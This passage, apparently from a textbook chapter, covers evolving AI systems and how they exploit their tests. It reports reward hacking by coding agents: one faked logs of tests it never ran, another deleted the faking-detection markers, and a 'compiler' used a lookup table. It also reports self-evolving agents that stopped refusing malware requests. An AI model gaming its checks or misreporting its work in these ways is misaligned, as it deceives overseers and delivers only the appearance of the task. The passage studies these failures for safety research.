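Opponents keep changing the problem that an agent faces. Another way to do this is to evolve the tasks themselves. The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, or POET, started with a two-legged walker and evolved ever more varied terrain for it, with hills, stumps and pits. Dharna, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula*, describe its main loop:

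1. Mutate existing terrains. Keep a new terrain only if it is neither too easy nor too hard, and give it a copy of its parent terrain's agent.
2. Train each agent on its own terrain.
3. From time to time, test every agent on every terrain. If another terrain's agent does better than the resident, a copy of it takes the resident's place.

The third step is *transfer*. Suppose the agent on a hilly terrain scores 60, and an agent trained on stumps scores 75 on the same hills. A copy of the stump agent replaces the hill agent and continues training on the hills. In earlier experiments with POET and related systems, agents trained directly on the hardest evolved tasks could not solve them, which suggests that the successful agents had built on skills learned on other tasks.

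Dharna and colleagues studied transfer in a system called PINSKY, which applies the POET loop to a simple maze game. The agent has to carry a key to a door while monsters chase it. PINSKY keeps 30 pairs of levels and agents. It rejects a new level as too easy if an agent that moves at random can finish it, and as too hard if a planning program can't.

The game's original scoring gave one point each for killing a monster, picking up the key and opening the door. Agents came to focus on killing monsters. Transfer could spread this behavior, because an agent that killed two monsters could replace one that had killed only one, even if that brought it no closer to the door. A new score depended on how fast the agent reached the door or, if it died, on how long it had survived. The agents solved 62% of the single-door levels with the old score, compared with 90% in one run and 83% in another with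 the new score.

To study transfer between different kinds of level, the researchers sorted the levels into "species" after each run, based on the numbers of doors, monsters, walls and keys and the lengths of the shortest routes to the key and the doors. Most transfers were within a species. In the six runs that rejected levels as too easy or too hard, 39% to 75% of solved levels involved transfer between species.

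The paper presents those percentages both as the share of solved levels that involved such a transfer and as the chance of solving a level after one, which are different quantities. Neither would prove that the transfers were necessary. Proving that would require runs in which agents could move within a species but not between species.

Dharna and colleagues connect these transfers to exaptation, because a behaviour that solved one challenge comes to solve another. The comparison fits some cases better than others. In one case where it fits less well, a mutation produced a new level by moving a monster onto the direct route to the key. An agent trained on this harder level never solved it, but it took over the parent level, which was then solved for the first time. That agent was still getting past monsters to reach a key and a door, so the transfer changed where it used its skill more than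 what the skill was for.

Transfers between species are better candidates for exaptation, but species is only a rough guide, because moving a single monster can greatly change a level's difficulty without changing its species. To establish exaptation, researchers would have to show that a behaviour served one function in the old level and a different one in the new level, as Lenski and colleagues did for the instructions that became part of EQU.

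Runs that accepted every new level support the idea that varied tasks matter. Most of their levels were very similar, transfers between species became rarer, and the agents solved only 61% of the single-door levels despite the better score. There were only two such runs, one with single-door levels and one with multi-door levels, and some of the levels may have been impossible.

### Coevolving tasks and language models

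Language models can now write the tasks too. Zong and colleagues survey systems that match the difficulty of new tasks to an agent's success rate or build new tasks from its failed attempts. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Sakana AI's AC/DC, in which both the tasks and a population of language models evolve.

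AC/DC starts with at least three versions of one language model that different developers or training runs have specialised, for example in mathematics or code, and doesn't train them further. To make an offspring, it subtracts the weights of the common base model from those of each of two parents, adds a weighted mix of the two differences to the base, and then adds a little noise.

Every model attempts the current tasks, and its list of passes and failures is its *skill vector*. Selection keeps the best model and those whose skill vectors differ most from the skill vectors of better models. A specialist can therefore survive among stronger generalists, much as an unusual warrior could survive in its own bin in Digital Red Queen. Another language model removes offspring that write gibberish.

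A larger, fixed language model writes the tasks. It writes a harder, easier or new version of an existing task depending on how many models solve it, together with a program that checks the answers. AC/DC discards tasks that are too similar to older ones or that no model can solve. At the end, it picks a team of three or eight models that together solve the largest number of evolved tasks.

Dai and colleagues then tested the teams on standard benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics, science and code, which had played no part in selection. Their main measure is *coverage*, the share of questions that at least one model in the team answers correctly. They also tested an automatic procedure that picks a single answer from the team's attempts. The numbers below are the teams' average lead in percentage points across four families of models:

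| Compared with | Coverage, team of 3 | Coverage, team of 8 | Single answer, team of 3 | Single answer, team of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hand-picked specialists | +3.99 | – | +1.34 | – |
| One general model, asked 3 or 8 times | +2.45 | +2.04 | +0.99 | +1.05 |
| A much larger model, asked once | +2.68 | +10.19 | −3.89 | −0.25 |
| GPT-4o, asked once | −4.52 | +2.99 | −10.82 | −7.17 |

Coverage makes large teams look good because it counts the best of many attempts. On questions with four possible answers, eight random guesses would include the right one 90% of the time. The second row makes a fair comparison by giving both sides the same number of attempts, and the lead is about 2 points. Most of that lead comes from one family, DeepSeek. Without DeepSeek, the average lead would be 0.15 points for teams of three and 0.37 for teams of eight.

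Changing the tasks during evolution seemed to help. Teams of eight that evolved together with their tasks covered 3.62 points more than teams that evolved on a fixed set of generated tasks.

The models also acquired traits outside the stated criterion. When asked for an analogy, one model wrote it as a Python function, probably a by-product of its descent from a specialist in code. Short answers, by contrast, were selected for, although nobody had asked for brevity. During evolution, AC/DC limited answers to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), which favored models that got to the point. The benchmarks cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, and the researchers suggest that the evolved models did better on some questions because they finished in time.

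Most of these models' knowledge came from pretraining and later specialisation. Dai and colleagues say that AC/DC finds new skills mainly by combining existing models, and that the starting models' abilities limit what it can produce. Comparing the team with repeated attempts by one general model gives a rough idea of how much evolution added. In three of the four families, the general model could cover almost as many questions as the team, given the same number of attempts. Some evolved models solved problems that all the comparison models had failed, but a few such examples aren't enough to tell whether the merged models had a new skill or could use old knowledge more reliably.

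### A society of language models without a score

POET and AC/DC change their tasks, but agents still survive by solving them. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulation with no set task, in which agents run by language models live on a grid. They move, gather and exchange energy, send messages and reproduce. Food is limited and every agent eventually dies. The agents differ in their personality traits, which are stable.

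The agents can also write *artifacts*, texts that stay on the grid after their authors die and that other agents can read, change and build on. The language models' weights normally stay fixed in simulations of this kind, so agents do not become more capable by inheriting better weights. Text accumulates instead, while scarcity and death determine which agents remain to write and read it.

The agents created so much text that a separate language model, the "AI Anthropologist", which never intervenes in their world, had to analyse it. *TerraLingua* reports that cooperative norms, a division of labour and attempts at government appeared, and that some artifacts formed branching family trees as agents built on earlier ones. Differences in outcome between runs could often be traced to particular inventions or forms of organisation. The paper also concludes that lasting artifacts support more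 complex behaviour and culture.

Pretraining makes these results hard to interpret as evolution. The training data contains many descriptions of villages, constitutions and shared work, so an agent that proposes a council may be repeating a familiar pattern, whether or not councils help agents on the grid survive. The appearance of a norm is therefore weak evidence of what the simulated world selected for. The family trees of artifacts are better evidence of accumulation, because later texts depend on earlier ones from the same run.

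Researchers could estimate how much pretraining contributed by describing the same situation to new agents that have no access to the artifacts. If those agents propose the same norms just as often, the norms came from pretraining. If only agents that inherited a long series of artifacts propose them, the population's history mattered. To show that selection also played a part, the researchers would need to find that groups with a norm survived better than otherwise identical groups without it. The AI Anthropologist learned from texts similar to those the agents learned from, so it may identify familiar institutions too readily. Human readers could check a sample of its judgements without knowing which run each text came from.

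### Different networks behind the same answers

All of these studies judge networks mainly by their behaviour. In 2025 Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley proposed the "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis, which holds that networks from open-ended search can have a very different internal organisation from networks trained by gradient descent to produce the same output. Dai and colleagues mention this concern as one reason not to rely on a single large model.

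If the hypothesis is right, two networks with identical scores could react differently to the same mutation or to further training, and so produce different side effects later. The evidence for it is still slight. AC/DC's benchmark scores can't add to it, because they measure the networks' answers and not the internal structure that produced them. AC/DC also starts from models trained by gradient descent, so its merged networks are not products of open-ended search alone.

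## How evolving systems exploit their tests

Most of the networks and models described so far got better at what their tests measured, and their side effects came with that improvement. A population can also raise its score by exploiting a loophole, as the robots that toppled forward did, without getting better at the task. AI researchers call this *reward hacking*.

Selection finds flaws in a test because it copies whatever scores higher, regardless of why. Lehman and colleagues point out that these flaws are often easier to reach than real solutions. A robot needs legs, joints and a controller that work together to walk, but it only has to be tall and stiff to fall over.

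### Why the best score is too good

Suppose a robot's score is the sum of two parts:

Score = Q + E

Suppose a robot's test score is the sum of Q, how well it really walks, and E, the error that comes from quirks of the test. Q and E are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average robot then has an error of zero, so the test looks fair. But a robot with a high score probably has both a high Q and a high E. Because Q and E vary equally, a robot that scores 3 has an expected value of 1.5 for each.

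The more robots the designers test, the higher the best score, and half of it is always error:

| Robots tested | Winner's expected score | Part due to error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

Larger populations still help in this example, because the winner's true ability rises as fast as its error. That changes if the error comes from a rare but powerful trick. Suppose E is zero for most robots, but one random design in 1,000 has a trick that adds 10 points:

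| Robots tested | Chance that at least one has the trick | Winner's expected error | Winner's expected true ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 10.0 | 1.5 |

Any robot with a trick that exploits the test beats all the robots without it. In a large population, the winner is therefore the best walker among the few robots that have the trick, and most of the good walkers lose. So designers who test 1,000 robots instead of 100 get a worse walker on average.

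Both tables cover a single round of testing. Over many generations, the effect of an error depends on whether it came from luck or a trick. Offspring inherit a trick in the genotype, and it works every time the designers repeat the same test, whereas a lucky measurement is not inherited and designers can detect it by repeating the test.

### Creatures that fell over

Karl Sims's creatures had bodies made of connected blocks and small neural networks that turned their joints. Bodies and networks evolved together, and a creature's fitness was its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped the creatures would evolve limbs or crawl like snakes. Instead, they evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, which turned their starting height into speed. Some added a somersault to travel farther. Sims removed this advantage by letting the bodies settle before each test.

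Peter Krcah later ran into the same problem when breeding creatures to jump. Krcah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored how far a creature lifted the block that had started lowest, but this measure also had a flaw. Some creatures now appeared to jump nearly ten times as high because they were long poles with a heavy head, which kicked off and fell head first so that the foot swung up.

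### Organisms that behaved differently when tested

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to study how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. The organisms could also evolve to copy themselves faster, which would have confused the results, so Ofria tried to prevent this. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent.

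Copying speeds stayed constant for a while and then started to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they detected those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main environment. Some of the programs in the Google study later did something similar with a register.

Ofria next gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main one. This helped, but copying speeds still rose, because some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performs such a task half the time has a 50% chance of passing the test, and it can still benefit from the task afterwards. Deleting the organisms that failed was enough for the population to evolve ways past the test, even though no organism ever received its test results. Ofria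 finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting any organism that was about to copy itself faster than its ancestors had.

These stories show that evolution can exploit a test in surprising ways, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising results and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, so the collection leaves out all the runs in which nothing surprising happened. They believe the most common surprise is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they did select for, but that is an impression rather than a count.

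### Agents that rewrite their own code

An evolving program may be able to change its test as well as its own behaviour. Lehman and colleagues describe programs exploiting their tests in GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving it and scores each version by how many tests it passes. One set of tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which is never out of order. In another experiment, a program deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the test then gave every program a perfect score.

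Language models have made this kind of evolution much more powerful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a system that evolves coding agents. An agent here is a language model plus the code that gives it tools and organises its work. The model stays fixed, and only the code around it evolves. The system starts with one simple agent and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has. Every agent keeps some chance of selection.
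2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. Test the new agent on programming problems.
4. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The archive keeps agents that score worse than their parents, and some of these were ancestors of the best agents. Over 80 rounds, the share of problems solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The gains were smaller when the system always built on the latest agent or when the original agent made all the changes. Many of the improvements carried over to other language models, so they were not just tricks for one benchmark.

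According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the developers' own account, one agent also faked a log showing that it had run and passed its tests, although it had run none. The false log then became part of the agent's input, so the agent later treated its changes as tested.

The developers tried to use evolution to stop agents from faking their use of tools. They scored how well each agent avoided faking and had the system improve that score. Many of the resulting agents did address the problem, but one got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring function used to detect faking, although its instructions had told it not to. The developers noticed because the archive records every change. They don't report how often this happened.

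### Speedups that were not real

Sakana AI had run into a flawed test a few months earlier. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) used language models and evolution to write faster *kernels*, the small programs that do the calculations on a graphics processor. They reported speedups of up to 381 times over PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks. They had already discarded some early results in which the system reused answers from a previous PyTorch run.

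Outside researchers could not confirm the remaining speedups. Gareth Halfacree's article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes Sakana AI's admission that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code". This flaw allowed some kernels to bypass the check for correct answers. The company apologised and revised its tests.

*EvoEngineer* (2025) reports a retest of the kernels that Sakana AI had released. The number of tasks with a successful kernel fell from 63 to 22, and the median speedup fell from 1.13 to 0.82, so the typical kernel was slower than PyTorch. The higher figures came from a script that Sakana AI had not published, so the comparison is approximate. A new search with the flaw repaired reached a median speedup of 1.10, which suggests that the method did work but that its real gains were small.

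Sakana AI's follow-up study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), found flaws in the tasks as well. The researchers evolved kernels for 200 tasks from KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, and measured an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they excluded the tasks with known flaws, the average fell to 1.49 times. Some kernels had apparent speedups of 50 to 120 times because they skipped calculations that did not affect the tested result or worked only for the test's particular inputs.

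Mathematicians have had similar trouble with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used it on 67 problems and improved on the best known solution in several, but they also observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was a checker that tested a condition only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the checker looks at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) passes because it equals 1 at all of these points, even though it falls to −1 halfway between them.

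A perfect score can be a sign that the test is flawed. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which describes another mathematical use of AlphaEvolve, mentions apparently perfect scores that came from weak tests or defects in the scoring. Mathematicians can at least check the winning construction by other means, and Georgiev and colleagues had a computer verify one of their proofs completely.

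### How often it happens

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an earlier study by the same team, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which measured rates of reward hacking. The researchers gave agents 43 kernel tasks and 10 optimisation problems, such as scheduling and packing. An agent had 100 steps to improve its code and could see only a public score. The researchers then measured a private score that was closer to real use. For kernels, the public score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the private score was the speed of training a whole neural network that used it. For the optimisation problems, the private score covered more test cases.

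They counted a result as reward hacking if the public score improved and the private score did not. With no countermeasures, the rates were:

| Language model | Kernels | Optimisation problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

Across all settings tested, the rates were 73.8% for kernels and 46.8% for optimisation problems. The differences between models on the optimisation problems are uncertain, since there were only ten problems and the rates for two models varied by more than 10 percentage points between runs.

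Longer searches made the problem worse. After 10 steps, the share of kernel tasks with a public improvement was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a private improvement, and after 100 steps the gap was 57.8 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents find most real improvements early and that later steps increasingly find ways to raise only the public score.

These rates can include legitimate kernels as well as broken ones. If a calculation takes up 2% of training time, a legitimate kernel that does it twice as fast shortens training by only 1%, which can easily disappear in the noise. The study would count that kernel as reward hacking if the measured training speed was no higher than before. Other kernels in the same category were broken, for instance because they switched off the calculations that a network needs in order to learn. The study doesn't report how many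 were of each kind.

In the main SpecBench experiments, agents built 30 larger programs, such as databases and compilers, and could see tests of single features. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. Zhao and colleagues read a sample of the programs and found few deliberate exploits. More often, the agent had written each feature separately. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its functions for grouping and joining tables could not share information.

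The most extreme exploit was a supposed C compiler that looked up the correct outputs for the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search algorithm had both programs and selected the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

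### Hidden tests

Selecting on hidden tests would have rejected the lookup table. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used hidden tests in AIDE², a system that evolves the code of an AI research agent. Each version of the agent sees only public scores while it works on its tasks. The system then keeps a new version only if it does better on private data that the agent never sees. In eight days, it tested 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

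Srikanth and colleagues then measured reward hacking on 38 combinations of kernels and neural networks, a kind of task that was not used in selection. The rate was 55% for the first agent and 32% for the last, compared with 39% for an agent that people had developed over two years. The drop was a welcome side effect, since nobody had selected for it. A likely reason is that agents that rely on tricks do badly on private data, but the researchers don't know which rewrites were responsible. The evidence is also thin, because the drop was nine of the 38 combinations in a single run and the measurement uses the same broad definition of reward hacking.

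The last agent had other side effects. It included a rule against choosing solutions with suspiciously lucky scores, but when the researchers replayed its decisions, they found that the rule had never changed any of them. The rule is a by-product, like the robots' nodding. The agent also contained a repair to one of its own tests, which had crashed whenever a single case failed, so a system that rewrites code can evidently fix a broken test as well as exploit it.

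One weakness of hidden tests is that they are hidden only from the agents. Selection still acts on the hidden scores, so the best of 100 agents will tend to have errors that favour it on those tests too, like the best of 100 robots. Ofria's organisms evolved around a test in this way. Srikanth and colleagues therefore also tried the final agent on four benchmarks that had not affected selection. It matched or beat the human-designed agent on all four, but an earlier version did better than the final one on two of them.

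The second weakness is that hidden tests can miss the same faults as the visible ones. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler passed a standard collection of more than 900 test programs, but only 83.3% of SpecBench's hidden tests. In most of the failures, it accepted an invalid program that it should have rejected. All the programs in the standard collection were valid, so holding some back as a hidden test would not have revealed the problem.

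Showing agents more of the tests doesn't reliably narrow the gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests either. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests of features working together, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points for one database but rose by 25 points for the C compiler. It hardly changed on several other tasks.

### Stricter checks

Designers can also look for exploits directly. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes several layers of checks for evolved kernels. The system keeps the correct answers out of memory that a kernel could read, and it inspects the code for attempts to alter the timing or the test. It also tells the agent not to cheat, but the designers don't rely on that instruction. The Darwin Gödel Machine supports their caution, because one of its agents removed the markers used to detect hallucinated tool use despite being told not to.

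Such checks stop the exploits that designers have thought of. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model that learned to write kernels by trial and error. Its predecessors often just copied the PyTorch code they were supposed to replace. A stronger model stopped doing that but replaced only the easy parts of a calculation and left the slow part to PyTorch. The developers then gave a score of zero to any answer that still used PyTorch's functions. They also explain that hard tasks make the problem worse, because if a model can't yet write a correct kernel, flawed ones may be the only ones that earn a reward. A stricter check removes that reward but doesn't make the task easier, so learning may stall.

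Language models can look for faults that nobody has listed, but they make mistakes. Lange and colleagues trained three models to spot different kinds of error in kernels, and they were right 73% to 82% of the time. Filtering kernels this way saves time on the graphics processor, which tests the remaining ones anyway. The models would be a weak safeguard on their own because a search produces so many candidates. If a checker misses one faulty kernel in five, selection will copy the fastest of those it misses. Even with stricter tests, some of the evolved kernels lost their advantage on inputs of a different size.

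A language model that reads the code may detect cheating better than hidden tests do. Zhao and colleagues attribute this finding to *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark in which coding agents can tamper with their tests.

In the study of self-improving agents, having the model review its own progress for signs of reward hacking gave mixed results. With a 15% chance of a review after each step, the rate of reward hacking on kernels fell from 78.5% to 61.5%. With a 10% or 20% chance, it didn't fall. There is no obvious reason why only the middle setting should work, so part of the improvement may be chance. A review after every apparent improvement lowered the rate on kernels to 59.1% but raised it on the optimisation problems from 44.1% to 64.8%.

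### Changing the test

Designers can also replace a test once they find that a population exploits it. Sims, Krcah and Ofria each did this, and in two of the three cases the first replacement was also flawed. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for AI agents and found that language models could cheat on 323 of them (16%), given only the task description. Their "hacker–fixer loop" automates the repair of tests by repeatedly strengthening them against new exploits.

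A loop like this can only fix exploits that its hacker finds, so evolving agents that are better at finding flaws than the hacker will still get through. A changing test also has the problems of any coevolving opponent. A new version may let an old exploit back in, much as competing populations lose the ability to beat opponents they no longer meet, so designers need to keep the old checks. Scores from different versions of a test also aren't comparable, which makes it hard to tell whether a population is still improving. Designers can test old and new agents again on the latest version, though this takes more computing.

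## Safety properties that selection does not measure

Repairing a test stops agents from cheating for points, but it doesn't protect abilities that the test leaves out. Suppose designers start with a language-model coding agent that refuses to write malware. They copy it, vary the copies and keep those that fix the most bugs. After many generations the agents fix far more bugs, but they also write malware for anyone who asks. This unwanted change could have come about in three ways.

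### Three causes of loss

The refusals may have disappeared through *correlated change*, much as selection for speed made the robots nod. For example, an agent might acquire the instruction "always deliver working code", which helps it fix faults but also discourages it from refusing. Correlated change can also help the designers, as it probably did when AIDE²'s later agents hacked their rewards less often.

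*Drift* is change by chance. If refusing harmful requests doesn't affect the score, selection doesn't remove agents that have lost the ability to refuse. Random changes damage a working trait more often than they improve it, so the population tends to lose this ability over time. Hintze's small language models lost facts through the same process.

*Direct selection* acts against refusals if refusing lowers an agent's score. For example, a benchmark might include harmless security tasks that look dangerous, and cautious agents would lose points by declining them.

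The speed of the loss doesn't identify the cause. If one copy in 100 loses the ability to refuse and none regains it, drift leaves on average only 37% of agents able to refuse after 100 generations. Direct selection can be slower. If refusing lowers an agent's score by 2%, agents reproduce in proportion to their scores, and 99% of them refuse at the start, selection takes about 230 generations to reduce the share that refuse to 50%.

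Experiments can separate the causes better:

| Experiment | If the cause is correlated change | If it is drift | If it is direct selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose parents at random instead of by score | Refusals mostly survive | Refusals decay about as before | Refusals mostly survive |
| Restore refusals in an evolved agent and change nothing else | Score stays the same | Score stays the same | Score falls |
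| Remove the tasks on which refusing costs points | Loss continues | Loss continues | Loss stops |

Restoring refusals without changing anything else may be difficult. If one instruction both improves the code and weakens refusals, deleting it to restore refusals also lowers the score, which makes a correlated change look like direct selection against refusals. Removing the tasks that penalise refusals avoids this problem. Several causes can also act at once, so researchers would need to repeat each experiment in many populations and compare how much of the loss of refusals remains.

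### Agents that changed themselves

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents that improve themselves become less safe. It examined changes to four parts of an agent: its language model's weights, its memory, its tools and its workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). Only the workflow experiment selected among competing variants. In the others, a single agent trained on tasks it had made, stored its own experience, or wrote and collected tools. Those experiments show how self-improvement can affect safety, but they provide little evidence about selection in populations.

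For memory and workflow, Shao and colleagues measured responses to 160 requests for malicious code, a benchmark called RedCode-Gen:

| What changed | Language model | Requests refused, before → after | Successful attacks, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |

A search program called AFlow started with a one-step workflow that prompted a model for an answer. Over 20 rounds, it modified the workflow and tested the results on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. The winning workflow generated three separate answers and then had the model choose among them. Shao and colleagues found that this last step tended to select detailed answers, even when the details made malware more harmful.

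A rough calculation suggests how much this step could matter. If each of three responses had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals 4.8% of the time. A step that always preferred an answer to a refusal would therefore leave about 5% of requests refused, close to the measured 5.6%. Three responses to the same request are not independent, so the match may be partly luck.

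The case looks like correlated change. HumanEval's exercises are harmless, so a workflow could not lose points there for refusing to write malware, and the step that chose the best code also discarded refusals. But the result comes from one evolved workflow. To rule out drift, researchers would have to test workflows picked at random from similar searches. They could also add the choosing step to the original workflow and see whether refusals fall by the same amount. When Shao and colleagues added a safety instruction to the choosing step, refusals rose only to 13.1%.

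A coding agent called SE-Agent worked through software faults for three rounds and summarised its successful strategies. When the researchers added these summaries to its prompt as memory and repeated the safety test, the agent refused less often. The model's weights had not changed, so it had not lost its ability to refuse, and deleting the summaries should restore the refusals. Repeating the test with unrelated text of the same length would show whether the strategies caused the drop or any long text would have. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%.

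In a second memory experiment, which had a clearer control, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback each action received. In one case, a medical agent that had learned to reassure its users suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. Across seven language models, agents with these memories behaved unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average, while agents without them never did.

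The memories clearly caused the behaviour, but the researchers had written histories in which it succeeded. In one simulated sales scenario, they instructed the customer to give a high rating only if the agent lied about the product. Because the feedback rewarded the unsafe behaviour itself, these cases are closer to direct selection than to either of the other causes.

The change could also be sudden. One customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed because it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings.

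Retraining a model's weights eroded safety more gradually. In a method called Absolute-Zero, one model invents coding tasks, solves them and learns from the results. Shao and colleagues tested four models before and after this training, along with a larger model from a related method, AgentGen, and all five became less safe. When the researchers repeated Absolute-Zero's training for 200 steps and tested the models every ten steps, safety declined progressively. A third system, SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

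The models became less safe even when their training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Direct selection against refusals is therefore an unlikely explanation for the decline in Absolute-Zero, but correlated change and drift remain possible. Researchers could try to separate these two by training the same models for the same number of steps with rewards unrelated to solving the tasks. If safety fell just as far, success at coding would not be the cause. Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training may be too shallow to survive later changes. A short round of new safety training raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

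**Tools.** In the tool experiments, eight language models each received 25 pairs of tasks. The first task invited the agent to write a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive, and the second gave it a chance to reuse the tool where a security flaw would matter. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. This rate measures carelessness. The study doesn't compare these agents with ones that wrote new code each time, so reuse may not have made them any less safe.

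Agents also rarely noticed malicious code hidden in public software. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.28% of the time to turn such software into a tool, but an explicit instruction to check for danger raised this to 69%. The model could evidently recognise many of the threats but had not been checking for them. A test that only counts failures cannot distinguish this from an inability to recognise threats.

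### When a rule of conduct costs points

A test that rewards only the task can select directly against good conduct. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study this with a model in which each copy of an agent chooses between completing its task and following a rule. In each generation, the environment rewards one of these choices, the same one for all copies, and only the copies that made that choice reproduce.

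Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in 20%, and each successful copy leaves two offspring. The long-run growth of the population depends on how its members divide:

| Share choosing the task | Average growth per generation |
|---|---|
| 50% | × 1.00 |
| 80% | × 1.21 |
| 99% | × 0.79 |
| 100% | Extinct the first time the environment rewards the rule |

The best division matches the environment's frequencies, with 80% of copies choosing the task and 20% observing the rule. A copy that always chose the task would succeed 80% of the time, compared with 68% for a copy following this mixture, but if every copy always chose the task, the whole population would die together. In a training environment that rewards only the task, the best share of copies choosing the task is 100%, and every copy that observes the rule slows the population's growth.

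This protection for good conduct depends on all copies facing the same reward at the same time. If each copy's reward were drawn independently, a population that always chose the task would grow by a factor of 1.6, compared with 1.36 for the mixture. Selection would then remove good conduct even though the environment rewarded it a fifth of the time. An evaluation that averages many separate tasks for each agent is closer to this independent case. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the best division can change when their assumptions don't hold.

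Giving the rule a fixed weight in the score may not protect it either, because a valuable enough task outweighs any such rule, even one that people never want broken. In a hypothetical example, an agent breaks a rule with probability 1/(1 + e^(5 − v)), where v is the value of the task and 5 is the weight of the rule. The agent breaks the rule about 5% of the time when v is 2, and over 99% of the time when v is 10.

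Brennan and colleagues therefore consider *socialization*, in which an agent counts how often people reward each choice in a situation and makes each choice at that rate. Suppose that in some situation people have rewarded following the rule 100 times and have never rewarded doing the task. Ignoring the agent's starting assumptions, ten rounds of task-only training raise its rate of violations from zero to 10/110, or 9%, and 100 rounds raise it to half. An agent with 1,000 such experiences would need 1,000 rounds to reach half. But if an agent remembers only its last 50 experiences, 50 rounds of task-only training erase everything people taught it.

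A built-in prohibition would survive that training, but designers couldn't rely on experience to correct it if it were mistaken. Brennan and colleagues think prohibitions are most useful where a single violation could end a deployment. Training targets and memory also mattered in their experiments with small neural networks, but those results don't establish that large language models learn or forget rules in this way.

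### Faster adaptation to the right or wrong target

All of these losses depend on the number of generations, and AI systems may need fewer generations than organisms do. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a similar model to compare three kinds of evolution after a change in the environment. In its example, the best share of individuals choosing one of two actions rises from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage with the new share, and the rest start with the old one.

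- **Darwinian evolution.** Inherited behaviour stays fixed, and the population adapts only as the better lineage outgrows the other.
- **Lamarckian evolution.** Individuals learn and pass on what they have learned. In each generation, the lineage with the old behaviour closes a fixed fraction of its distance from the best behaviour.
- **Agent-directed evolution.** Agents also generate several variants of themselves, keep the one that an evaluator judges best, and then learn from there.

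The distance that remains after one generation of agent-directed evolution is

New distance = (1 − λ) × (1 − ρU) × old distance

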